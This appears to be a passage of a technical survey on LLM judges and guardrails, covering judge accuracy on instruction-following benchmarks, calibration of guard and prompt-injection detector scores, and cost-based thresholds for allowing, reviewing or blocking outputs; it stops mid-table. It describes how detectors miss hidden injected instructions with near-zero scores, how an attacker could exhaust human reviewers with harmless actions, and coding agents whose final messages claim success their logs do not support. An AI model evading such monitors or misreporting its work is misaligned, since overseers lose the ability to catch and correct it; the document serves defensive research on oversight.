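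Lee and colleagues tested some judges both with and without reasoning, for a total of 11 sets of results. Accuracy ranged from 0.770 to 0.858 and was lower than the constant judge's in eight of the 11. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.441 to 0.637 and was higher than the constant judge's in all 11.

Lee and colleagues broke down the results for representative judges by label. F1 was high for "yes", lower for "no" and by far the lowest for "partial". Most judges labelled partly met requirements "yes" more often than "partial", an error that lets a faulty output through a guardrail. The exact scores are uncertain because there are only 33 partial cases and the boundary between "partial" and the other labels is sometimes a matter of opinion.

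For the repeated runs, the researchers ran each judge five times with some randomness and counted the requirements on which the five verdicts weren't all the same. They then turned the randomness off and changed the order or layout of the judge's prompt, or reworked the response in ways that human reviewers had confirmed would not affect the labels. The figures in the repeated-runs column tend to be higher partly because five runs have more chances to differ. Any two of Gemini's runs disagreed on only 3.3% of the requirements.

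An unstable judge could block a reply one day and allow the same reply the next. But a stable judge can still be inaccurate, as when it gives every reply the same score. With reasoning, Claude Haiku became slightly more accurate but much less consistent.

### One requirement at a time

Judges look better in Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, which presents 2,458 checks with human labels. Each check tests whether a research report or a coding agent's log meets a single requirement. The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on met requirements and its accuracy on broken ones, so a judge that always answers "yes" scores 50%.

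The best judges were about as accurate as the people who labelled the data. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7% on the research reports, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% on the coding logs. When Peng and colleagues compared the human annotators' first answers with the final labels, the annotators averaged 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the logs. This result applies only to clear requirements, because the researchers had removed any that were subjective, combined several conditions or lacked the evidence to settle them. The judges also had an easier task than in MCJudgeBench, where judges received the whole list of requirements at once and had to choose among three labels.

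Checking several requirements in one call saves money, but it can reduce accuracy. With four or five requirements per call, every model Peng and colleagues tested did worse on the coding logs, often by more than ten percentage points. On the research reports, which are about a seventh as long, the changes were small and went in both directions.

A majority vote over three to five runs of the same judge improved accuracy, and more runs added little. Voting removes random errors, but it can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. The three leading models made mostly different mistakes (the average overlap was 16% on research reports and 21% on coding logs), so a vote among different models might correct more errors.

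The errors also differ in direction. GPT-5.4 was often too strict on coding logs, where it treated optional steps as compulsory, but it was too permissive on research reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps in coding logs. A prompt that demanded explicit and complete compliance raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding logs by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A stricter prompt doesn't always make a better judge, so operators have to test each combination of model and prompt on their own outputs.

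### Company guidelines in customer dialogues

A customer-service guideline may apply only at one step of a conversation, so a judge first has to work out which guideline applies to each reply. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *COMPLIBENCH* with 318 simulated dialogues in healthcare, insurance and air travel. They replaced some of the simulated agent's guidelines with incompatible ones but gave the judge the originals. The dialogues average 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations.

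The table shows the healthcare results. A compliant turn counts as correct only if the judge gives the right verdict and names the right guideline. A dialogue counts as correct only if the judge gets both right at every turn.

| Judge | Compliant turns correct | Violations caught | Whole dialogues correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.4% | 94.8% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.3% | 90.4% | 39.4% |
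| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 77.7% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 15.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3% | 26.0% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for this task | 87.1% | 88.7% | 45.7% |

GPT-5 scored some compliant turns too strictly, for example by requiring exact wording that the guideline didn't call for. It was also too lenient on some violations, such as when an agent kept talking instead of transferring the customer to a person.

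The judge's errors most often came from choosing the wrong guideline, which accounted for 57% of the errors on compliant turns and 70% of the missed violations. On a compliant turn, this may do no harm. In one example, the judge correctly found no violation in a polite goodbye but matched it to the rule about transferring calls. The wrong choice matters more when an agent's mistake resembles a different step of the procedure, because the judge then checks the reply against that step and finds nothing wrong. Software that already tracks the current step could give the judge the correct guideline, which might prevent many of these misses.

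GPT-5 wrongly flagged at most 7.1% of the compliant healthcare turns. This figure is an upper bound because some of its errors there were only wrong guideline names. More than one in five turns in this benchmark are violations. If only one in a hundred were, GPT-5's precision could be as low as 10%.

These violations are probably harder to detect than ordinary ones, because Yang and colleagues kept only altered guidelines whose effect an LLM judge had failed to flag. Some of the replies may not break the original guideline as a result, and a judge that correctly passes such a reply loses credit.

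The small model's improvement is impressive, since all 1,400 of its training examples came from the airline domain. But the same software generated the training and test dialogues, so the model may have learned to recognise that software's typical violations. The improvement might be smaller on dialogues with real customers.

### Instructions that last for many turns

Users also set lasting rules, such as a request to answer in at most 100 words from now on. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, using rules taken from real chats. A turn passes only if the reply meets every rule in force at that point.

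Accuracy fell between the first and last turns in every setting. The average drop across 11 models was 26% with one rule, 38% with three rules from the start and 63% when the user added rules one by one. When a new rule replaced the old one, accuracy returned to about its starting level and then fell again. A model that follows a rule at first may stop following it later, so it makes sense to keep checking adherence throughout a conversation.

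Part of the 63% drop comes from the scoring method. When rules are added as the conversation goes on, a model has to meet one rule in the first turn and three in the last. A model that met each rule 85% of the time, independently, would score 85% with one rule and 61% with three, even if it never forgot anything. But adding rules gradually also seems to make the task harder, since models eventually did worse than when they received all three rules at the start.

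Canaverde and colleagues tested the judge, GPT-oss-120B, on answers that other models had written either to follow a rule or to break it. It correctly classified 98.8% of the violations but only 88.3% of the compliant answers. If each reply had to follow three rules and the judge's errors were independent, a model that always complied would score only about 69%. The judge's true error rate may be lower, because the researchers manually checked only some of the answers, and some of the supposedly compliant ones may have broken their rule.

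In MCJudgeBench, by contrast, judges easily recognised when a requirement was met but struggled to recognise when one was broken. The difference probably arises because a model told to break a rule usually breaks it obviously, while a model that tries to follow a rule and fails often gets close. Most of the failures a guardrail has to catch are near misses, so its recall is likely to be well below 98.8%.

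The judge also needs a list of the rules still in force. With a ten-turn limit like the default in OpenAI's injection check, it would not receive a rule that the user set at the start of a 50-turn conversation. The application therefore has to keep the list separately and update it whenever the user adds or replaces a rule.

### Long agent logs

An agent's final message may claim success when its actions were wrong, so the judge has to examine the whole log. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked three people to label 200 runs of coding agents on tasks such as completing a function or deleting a file. The researchers also gave three LLM judges the task, its requirements and the full log. The judges had to answer "yes" for instruction following only if the agent had met all the requirements. In a separate question, they assessed whether the agent had read the files it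 needed and no others.

| Judge | Agreement with people, instructions | Cohen's kappa, instructions | Agreement with people, files read | Cohen's kappa, files read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0% | 0.37 | 96.5% | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.5% | −0.12 | 85.0% | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.5% | −0.03 | 85.0% | −0.01 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

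Claude's verdicts on instructions had an observed agreement of 68.5%, slightly below the roughly 72% expected by chance, as implied by their kappa of −0.12. If 70% of the runs had the same correct answer, a judge that always gave that answer would reach 70% agreement with a kappa of zero. Claude and DeepSeek did no better than such a judge. Their 85% agreement on files is also close to what chance would produce.

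Do and colleagues attribute the poor results on instructions to the length of the logs. The judge has to follow every action and work out whether the combined result satisfies the task. A later action may undo an earlier one, and the evidence for one requirement can be spread over many steps.

Length can't be the whole explanation, because the coding logs of Peng and colleagues average 49,400 tokens and their best judge still reached a balanced accuracy of 89.4%. Those judges checked one requirement at a time, while Do and colleagues' judges gave one verdict on all of them. The models and tasks also differed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of checking requirements separately. But accuracy also drops when judges check several requirements per call, so separate calls seem worthwhile for long logs.

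Some requirements can be checked without the log. Do and colleagues used code to compare the files before and after each run, which shows whether the agent created, changed or deleted anything it shouldn't have. Similarly, the shop can check in its database whether the agent cancelled order 123 and no other, instead of asking a judge to work this out from the log.

### When instructions conflict

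In the shop example, the customer may have asked for the forbidden refund. The reply then follows the user but breaks the system prompt, and a judge can't score it without a rule for which has priority. By the usual convention, the system prompt outranks the user and a tool output has no authority of its own, so ignoring an injected instruction doesn't count against the agent.

There are exceptions. A user can give a tool output authority by asking the agent to complete a to-do list, and an operator may let users change defaults such as the length or language of a reply. When two instructions from the same user conflict, the later one normally replaces the earlier one.

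Scoring weights can unintentionally give the system prompt priority over the user. Under Cloudera's default weights, a harmless reply that obeys the user against the system prompt scores 70. A refusal that obeys the system prompt scores 80, even if the judge gives it no points for relevance. With a threshold of 75, only the refusal passes.

Two rules in a system prompt can also be hard to follow together. In an example that Peng and colleagues adapted from a real case, the system prompt tells an agent not to reveal secret keys or mention this rule. A user asks for a key, and the agent refuses but cites the rule as its reason. An LLM judge had to decide whether the agent had avoided quoting or paraphrasing the system prompt. It answered "yes" because the agent had kept the key secret, which is a different requirement.

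Other requirements are hard to meet together even though they don't contradict each other. Purpura and colleagues found that nearly all the models they tested had trouble combining required keywords with a readability target, probably because the keywords were often long or technical. If an all-must-pass rule flags many outputs because of such a pair, it may be better to change the instructions.

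The benchmarks provide little evidence on how well judges handle conflicting instructions, because their creators mostly removed the conflicts. Zhou, Lu and colleagues filtered out illogical combinations from IFEval, Yang and colleagues revised guidelines that contradicted each other, and Canaverde and colleagues used only compatible sets of rules. Purpura and colleagues mention IHEval, a benchmark of conflicts between system and user prompts, but it tests whether models follow the right instruction, not whether judges can score the result.

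To score adherence, a judge needs the output, the list of requirements, and any relevant tool outputs. It also needs to know each requirement's source and priority, when it applies, and whether partial compliance counts as a failure. The prompt that Lee and colleagues used is a reasonable starting point, since they told the judge to consider each requirement separately and not to reward fluent writing. But its only labels are "yes", "partial" and "no", and none of these fits a requirement that doesn't apply, such as a rule about how to word a refusal when the agent had nothing to refuse. Adding a "not applicable" label would cover such cases.

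## Turning a raw score into a probability

An operator weighing missed violations against false flags needs to know how likely each output is to be a violation. A raw score doesn't provide this probability. A detector may correctly rank an output scored 0.8 above one scored 0.6, even if only 20% of the outputs scored 0.8 are violations. Calibration is the agreement between scores and the observed frequency of violations. Developers can measure it and partly correct it, but the correction only holds for traffic like the data they used.

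### Where the number comes from

A classifier's score comes from its logits, and an LLM judge's score can come from the probabilities of its possible verdicts, as with the judges tested on AgentDojo. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) write the beginning of the judge's answer themselves, so that the next token is the verdict. If "Safe" has a probability of 0.72 and "Unsafe" 0.18, the score is 0.18 / (0.72 + 0.18), or 0.2.

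Some commercial services don't return token probabilities, so the developer has to ask the judge to write its confidence as a number. These numbers cluster on a few values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to classify film reviews and state its confidence. The model used only eight values, and it gave 95% for more than half of its answers. One threshold rejected the least confident 23.6% of answers and left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next available threshold rejected 39.7%.

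Where token probabilities are available, weighting each possible digit by its probability can give a finer score. If the first digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the second is certainly 5, the confidence is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 + 5, or 92. On the film reviews, this method gave 630 different values, but across four datasets it hardly improved calibration.

The confidence scores that models write out also tend to be too high. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on exam questions and maths problems. GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time when it reported a confidence of 95, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 79% of the time when it reported 100.

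A judge's written confidence may also refer to its verdict rather than to the probability of a violation. If a judge reports 90% confidence that an output is harmless, the violation score is 0.1. A developer who compares 0.9 with the threshold instead would flag the outputs that the judge rated safest.

When a judge writes its reasoning before the verdict, its token scores move towards 0 and 1. In one example from Chegini and colleagues, the probability of "unsafe" for a harmless message rose from 9% to 99% as the judge wrote its reasoning. Reasoning usually made judges more accurate, but it cut one fine-tuned safety judge's recall at a 1% false positive rate from 40.0% to 13.8%. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of one reasoning guard's scores were 0 or 1, which leaves almost no room to adjust a threshold.

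Even scores of the same kind aren't comparable between detectors. Shire and Kim found that, on the same data, the threshold with the highest F1 was 0.002 for ProtectAI v2 and 0.986 for another public classifier. When they trained their own DeBERTa classifier five times with different random seeds, the best threshold varied between 0.01 and 0.904, although F1 was almost the same each time. A threshold chosen for one version of a detector may therefore be wrong for the next.

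### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of the gap between scores and frequencies. It sorts outputs into bins by score and compares the mean score in each bin with the share of violations:

ECE = sum over bins of (outputs in bin / all outputs) × |share of violations − mean score|

Suppose a detector scores 100 outputs at 0.9, of which 70 are violations, and another 100 at 0.1, of which 10 are violations. The gap is 0.20 in the first bin and zero in the second, so:

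ECE = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10

Many studies of guard models use another version of the ECE, which compares the detector's confidence in its verdicts with its accuracy. With a threshold of 0.5, all 200 verdicts in the example have a confidence of 0.9, and 70 + 90 = 160 of them are correct. The accuracy is 0.8, so the ECE is again 0.10. The two versions don't always agree.

A low ECE doesn't make a detector useful. If a detector scored all 200 outputs at 0.4, its ECE would be zero, since 80 of them are violations, but its scores couldn't separate violations from harmless outputs. Because ECE is an average, it can also hide a few very confident errors. *Safety Reconstructed* therefore reports the share of examples that a guard misclassifies with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard did poorly on this measure despite being one of the strongest classifiers in the comparison.

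### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

These three corrections convert each old score into a new one. The developer fits them on labelled outputs that the detector didn't see in training.

Temperature scaling turns a score p into log odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), and divides them by a number T:

new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A T above 1 moves every score towards 0.5. The developer chooses the T that makes the observed labels most probable. In the example, T is about 1.59, which turns 0.9 into 0.8 and 0.1 into 0.2. The confidence version of ECE falls to zero, because every verdict now has a confidence of 0.8 and 80% are correct. The violation version stays at 0.10, because temperature scaling made the high score more accurate but made the low score, which had been right, less accurate.

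Platt scaling has two parameters and can treat the two ends differently:

new score = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

With a = 0.69 and b = −0.67, the scores become 0.70 and 0.10, which match the observed frequencies. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never falls as the score rises, without assuming a fixed formula. If a group with higher scores contains a smaller share of violations than the group below it, the method merges the two groups. In the example, it also gives 0.70 and 0.10.

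A few hundred labelled outputs may be enough for temperature or Platt scaling. Isotonic regression usually needs a thousand or more, because each step depends only on outputs with nearby scores. The sample also needs enough violations. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample of 2,000 outputs contains about two, so a developer has to add known violations and then correct for the higher prevalence.

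None of the three methods can rank a lower-scoring output above a higher-scoring one, as long as a is positive in Platt scaling. Isotonic regression can create ties by merging groups, but otherwise AUROC and recall at a 1% FPR stay the same.

Temperature scaling also leaves every score on the same side of 0.5. With a T of about 2, Shire and Kim cut their DeBERTa classifier's ECE from 0.011 to 0.005, but the classifier wrongly flagged 38% of the harmless security prompts both before and after. Platt scaling and isotonic regression can move a score across 0.5, but moving the threshold on the raw scores would have the same effect.

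### Overconfident guard models

The broadest test of guard calibration is *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Hongfu Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024). It covers nine models that classify prompts or replies as harmful, tested on twelve benchmarks. The guards' average ECE ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% for prompts and from 11.4% to 28.0% for replies. They were typically overconfident, with most verdicts at a confidence above 90%.

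Calibration was worse for prompts containing jailbreaks. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on them but an ECE of 34.9%. Calibration also depended on which model wrote the reply. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% for replies from Qwen and 37.3% for those from Koala. Some of this variation is probably noise, since ECE tends to be too high in small samples, but a company that replaces its main model should check the guard's calibration again.

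Some of the reply scores also depended on the prompt when they should have reflected the reply. When Liu and colleagues replaced every reply with a single space, Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 63% after harmless prompts and 16% after harmful ones. Rescaling the scores can't remove this dependence.

Their corrections helped only a little. They fitted a temperature on one benchmark and applied it to the others, which lowered the average ECE on replies for eight of the nine guards, by at most 3.3 percentage points. For the ninth, MD-Judge, which was the best-calibrated guard on replies, ECE rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

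They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. The developer gives the guard an input without content, such as a space, then divides the guard's class probabilities for each real input by those it gave for the empty one. On prompts, this lowered the average ECE for five of the six guards tested but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard gives a space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 0.995 / 0.005, or 199. This raises a 1% probability of "unsafe" to 67%. On replies, the method made seven of the nine guards worse.

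Temperature scaling worked much better in Hu's *Safety-Flag* (2026) than in Liu and colleagues' study, cutting the ECE of six general language models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The models were very overconfident, with fitted temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0. Hu fitted each temperature on half of a pool of test items and measured ECE on the other half, while Liu and colleagues applied theirs to benchmarks they had not been fitted on. This probably explains much of the difference, although the two studies also tested different models.

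Hu's test items come from seven safety benchmarks, with about 200 from each, half of them harmful. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo 2 7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. OLMo had nearly the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the six models, so choosing a model by calibration alone could lead to one that misses over half of the harmful items. Llama's overall ECE of 0.37 doesn't show that its ECE was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones.

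Hu also tested four dedicated guards on six of the benchmarks.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |

The guards had fewer false positives and better calibration than the average general model, but two of them missed far more harmful items. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, which explains many of its misses. WildGuard and Aegis have an advantage because their training data overlaps with some of the benchmarks.

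The general models' written confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities, but the token probabilities were better at separating correct verdicts from errors. Token probabilities are therefore the better choice for a developer who plans to recalibrate, because recalibration can correct the scores' scale but not their ranking.

Small changes to the prompt can undo a calibration. In Hu's test, the models answered "A" to flag an item and "B" to let it pass. On a benchmark of moral judgements, OLMo flagged 3% of the harmless items and missed 80% of the harmful ones. When Hu swapped the letters, OLMo flagged 73% of the harmless items and missed 2% of the harmful ones.

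### When violations become rarer

A calibrated score includes the prevalence in the data used to fit it. In the example with 200 outputs, 40% are violations, and a corrected score of 0.70 means that 70% of similar outputs are violations. On a service where only 0.1% of outputs are violations, the same score means something very different. If the detector still gives violations and harmless outputs the same distributions of scores as before, the correction is:

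new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

The old odds are 0.7 / 0.3, the old prevalence odds are 80 / 120 and the new prevalence odds are 1 / 999. The new odds for this score are therefore about 0.0035, so only about 0.35% of outputs with this score would be violations.

The correction multiplies all the odds by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking. In Platt scaling, it lowers b by 6.5. Temperature scaling can't make this adjustment, because it always leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. So the temperatures Hu fitted on half-harmful data would not give correct probabilities on a service where harmful content is rare.

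ECE is also less informative when violations are rare. A detector that scored every output at zero would miss every violation, but its ECE would equal the prevalence, which is 0.001 on this service. An ECE that low looks like excellent calibration.

### Attacks with scores near zero

When the type of attack changes, the distribution of scores changes too, and adjusting for prevalence is no longer enough. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested ProtectAI v2 and two versions of Prompt Guard 2. The study set each model's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts in a collection of direct prompts, and kept it fixed for jailbreaks and for instructions hidden in documents. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%.

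Biswas defines the severity of these errors as the mean of 1 − score over the missed attacks. Two missed attacks with scores of 0.02 and 0.40 give a severity of 0.79. Severity depends only on how safe the missed attacks appeared, not on how many there were or how much harm they would do. It was at least 0.99 wherever there were enough misses to measure it.

High severity was partly inevitable because the larger Prompt Guard's threshold was 0.004, so every attack it missed scored below that and had a severity above 0.996. But the missed attacks scored only about 0.001 to 0.007 on average, so they would also be missed at any ordinary threshold. Passing uncertain cases to a larger model wouldn't catch them either, because their scores are too low to count as uncertain.

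The larger Prompt Guard had an ECE of 0.062 in a test for hidden scams and misinformation in documents. Only 60 of the 838 documents contained an attack, so a detector that scored every document at zero would have had an ECE of 0.072. Biswas contrasts the model's ECE with its error of 0.907 on the attacks alone, which means the average attack scored about 0.09. That error isn't a measure of calibration in the usual sense, because a detector that scored every document at 0.072 would be perfectly calibrated on this set and have an error of 0.928 on the attacks.

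Biswas also chose new thresholds using harmless documents from the new setting. This didn't help the classifiers detect hidden instructions that change how a model answers, such as by making it reply in another language. At its old threshold, the larger Prompt Guard missed 69% of these attacks and flagged 14.5% of the harmless documents. At the new threshold, which brought its FPR back to 1%, it missed 96%. ProtectAI v2 missed 99% at its new threshold, and its AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing.

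An LLM judge, Qwen2.5-7B, missed 80.5% of the same attacks at its old threshold, but its AUROC was 0.909 and it flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents. A lower threshold should therefore catch many more attacks with few extra false flags.

*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested temperature scaling on 47,611 inputs from four collections of attacks and harmless prompts. For the larger Prompt Guard, temperature scaling lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.821 to 0.571 and raised the average score of a missed attack from 0.01 to 0.29. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector still missed the same 93% of attacks. For a GPT-5.5 judge, temperature scaling raised ECE from 0.221 to 0.269.

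Jev, a commercial model trained to give calibrated probabilities, was still poorly calibrated in this test. It had an ECE of 0.541 and missed 65% of the attacks at a threshold of 0.5. Attacks made up 88% of the inputs, and most of them came from BIPIA, which includes the harmless extra tasks that Meta doesn't count as attacks. The ECE figures would be very different on a service where attacks are rare, but the attacks that scored near zero would still look safe.

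## Choosing thresholds for allowing, reviewing and blocking

A calibrated score gives the probability that an output is a violation, but the right response also depends on how much harm a missed violation or a wrongful block would do. Only the operator can estimate that harm. Products nevertheless come with default or sample thresholds, which developers can easily mistake for recommendations.

### Default settings aren't comparable

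OpenAI's documentation sets the threshold for its injection check to 0.7, while Guardrails AI's *Prompt Injection Detector* (2025) defaults to 0.8. These numbers don't show which check is stricter, because the scores measure different things. OpenAI's score is a judge's confidence that an agent's action departs from the user's goal. The Guardrails AI detector asks a language model to score a prompt, and it counts emotional blackmail and requests for harmful actions as injection. By default, the detector does nothing when a prompt exceeds the threshold, whereas OpenAI's library blocks the call.

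*Guardrails AI*, MLflow's guide to using Guardrails AI detectors in MLflow, gives a threshold of 0.9 for jailbreaks and 0.7 for toxic language. It lists the categories of personal data to detect but gives no threshold for them.

Cloud services often use named levels, but "High" can mean opposite things, so copying a setting from one service to another can make a strict filter permissive. In AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a high filter strength is the strictest setting and blocks content classified as harmful with low, medium or high confidence. In Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, "High" is the most permissive level and flags only content with a high likelihood of violation.

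Google advises developers to start injection detection at "High" or "Medium and above", but says "Low and above" may suit applications where a missed attack would be critical. Its examples also vary between versions of Google Cloud's *Create and manage templates*, with one setting the injection filter to "High" and another to "Low and above".

A newer Amazon service returns scores and leaves the decision to the developer. According to AWS's *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API*, the only possible scores are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The score measures the model's confidence for personal data, but severity for injection, meaning how strongly the text matches the category. The sample code blocks harmful content at 0.8, sends it to a person at 0.4 and reports personal data at 0.7. Since no score falls between 0.6 and 0.8, the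 0.7 threshold has the same effect as 0.8.

Shire and Kim's classifiers needed different thresholds, and even versions of the same guard can need different ones. *PGuard* (2026) calibrates a separate threshold for every risk category in each version of its guard. For one kind of privacy risk in replies to text prompts, three versions built on the same Qwen model have thresholds of 45%, 56% and 91%.

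### A threshold from two costs

Let p be the calibrated probability that an output is a violation. C_FN is the cost of missing a violation, and C_FP is the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless output. Allowing the output has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Blocking is cheaper when:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so the operator can measure them in any unit. If the operator rates the harm of a missed violation at 500 and the harm of a wrongful block at 5, the threshold is 5 / 505, or about 0.01. The system should then block an output even if it is 98% likely to be harmless.

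The rule also shows how much worse one error would have to be than the other to justify a given threshold. If OpenAI's 0.7 were a threshold on a calibrated probability, it would be right only if blocking a harmless action were 2.3 times as bad as allowing a misaligned one. On the same assumption, the default threshold of 0.9 in a sample request for Microsoft's personal-data service would mean that masking a harmless word is nine times as bad as exposing personal data. Few operators would accept either ratio. These thresholds make more sense as cut-offs on uncalibrated scores, and a developer has to measure their effects.

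### Adding human review

Suppose a review carries a loss of 2, including the reviewer's time and the delay, and the reviewer is always right. The expected loss is now 500p for allowing the output, 2 for reviewing it and 5(1 − p) for blocking it.

| Probability of a violation | Allow | Review | Block | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 2.00 | 5.00 | Allow |
| 1% | 5.00 | 2.00 | 4.95 | Review |
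| 30% | 150.00 | 2.00 | 3.50 | Review |
| 80% | 400.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | Block |

Review becomes cheaper than allowing when 500p exceeds 2, which is at p = 0.004. Blocking becomes cheaper than review when 5(1 − p) falls below 2, which is at p = 0.6. The system should therefore allow outputs below 0.004, send those from 0.004 to 0.6 to a person and block those above 0.6. With a review cost of C_R, the two thresholds are:

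lower threshold = C_R / C_FN

upper threshold = 1 − C_R / C_FP

If a review cost more than about 4.95, the lower threshold would be above the upper one, and review would never be worthwhile.

These thresholds apply to probabilities, not raw scores. In the earlier precision example, an invented day of 100,000 outputs, violations made up 40% of outputs scored 0.9 or more, 3.2% of those scored from 0.7 to just under 0.9, and 0.08% of those scored from 0.3 to just under 0.7. The rule therefore sends all 1,089 outputs scored 0.7 or more to a person and blocks nothing automatically. A team that treated the raw scores as probabilities would block all 1,089, because their scores are above the 0.6 blocking threshold.

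| Policy | Cost for the day |
|---|---|
| Allow everything | 50,000 |
| Block scores of 0.7 or more | 9,995 |
| Review scores of 0.7 or more | 7,178 |
| Review scores of 0.3 or more | 21,674 |

Reviewing down to 0.3 would catch seven more violations, which saves 3,500, but the 8,998 extra reviews would cost 17,996.

Real costs are harder to obtain. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of a content moderation review by multiplying the reviewer's time by their hourly pay, and the cost of an error from the business lost when customers leave. A review cost about 64% as much as an error. At that ratio, review is worthwhile only when the automated decision is at least 64% likely to be wrong.

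Bachar and colleagues trained a small model to predict when a language model's decision is wrong, then chose the threshold with the lowest cost on validation data. For GPT-4o mini on a text benchmark, they report a cost of $38, compared with $127 if every automated decision stands. But their formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice, because it leaves the error's cost out of the total and then subtracts that cost as well. If reviews were free and caught every error, the formula would give a total cost of −$127 instead of $0.

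The published scores imply that 148 reviews caught about 105 of the 150 errors. If each review and each remaining error is charged once, the total is about $118, a saving of 7% instead of 70%. The predictor is still useful by this measure. Choosing cases to review by the gap between the language model's two highest token probabilities would cost about $207, more than no review.

### When reviewers make mistakes or run out of time

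Suppose reviewers miss 10% of violations and wrongly block 5% of harmless outputs. The expected cost of a review is then:

2 + 0.10 × 500p + 0.05 × 5(1 − p) = 2.25 + 49.75p

The lower threshold barely changes, from 0.004 to 0.005, but the upper one falls from 0.6 to 0.05. A missed violation does so much harm that the system should block a fairly suspicious output rather than send it to a reviewer who might release it by mistake.

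In the example, the system should now block the 150 highest-scoring outputs and send the next 939 for review, at a total cost of about 9,055. Sending both groups to these reviewers would cost about 11,928, more than blocking both without review.

A limit on the number of reviews also narrows the range sent to review. If reviewers are always right, reviewing an output in the top, most suspicious group saves 1.00 compared with blocking it, and reviewing one in the second group saves 2.84. When reviewers can take only 939 cases, they should get the second group, and the system should block the top group. Reviews save the most where allowing and blocking cost about the same, which in this example is at a probability of 0.01. An operator can find the right range by raising the review cost in the formulas until the expected number of cases fits the limit. At a review cost of 4, the thresholds are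 0.008 and 0.2.

Reviewers may also make more mistakes as their workload grows. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 cases and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further case, until reliability reaches a minimum of 20%. A guard scored 125 actions by a coding agent, about two thirds of which were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. When the guard sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. The best threshold sent 64% of the actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through.

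An attacker could exploit this by triggering many harmless actions for the reviewer to check. In Turan's simulation, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions for review let a malicious action through 40% of the time when it came after 50 harmless ones. A guard that sent only 26% for review let no malicious actions through until about 100 harmless ones had come first.

Turan assumed the rate of fatigue instead of measuring it, so we can't tell from the simulation how many cases a real person can handle. The share of dangerous actions was also larger than is typical. But if real reviewers tire in anything like the same way, lowering the review threshold can let more violations through, which the simple cost rule doesn't account for.

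A second model can review uncertain cases without fatigue, but it also makes mistakes. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), the guardrail blocks prompts with a risk score above 0.90, and a language model answers those below 0.30. The language model also answers the prompts in between, but Jev checks those answers before release. This second check covered 79 of 970 prompts and blocked 13 answers, seven to harmful prompts and six to harmless ones.

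Those 13 blocks look well worth it when a missed violation is weighted at 500 and a wrongful block at 5, in a study where 720 of the 970 prompts were harmful. If only one prompt in a thousand were harmful and the rates stayed the same, the second check would stop about one more harmful answer per 100,000 prompts and wrongly block about 2,400 harmless prompts. The number of wrongful blocks would probably be lower, because the study's harmless prompts come from XSTest, a collection of safe prompts that sound dangerous.

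A stronger reviewer can do much better. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested injection detection in legal contracts with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the first detector. To reduce false positives, it either flagged a contract only when Haiku was at least 95% confident or sent every contract that Haiku flagged to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 for review.

| Method | Recall | False-positive rate | Flagged among harmless texts addressed to a machine |
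|---|---|---|---|
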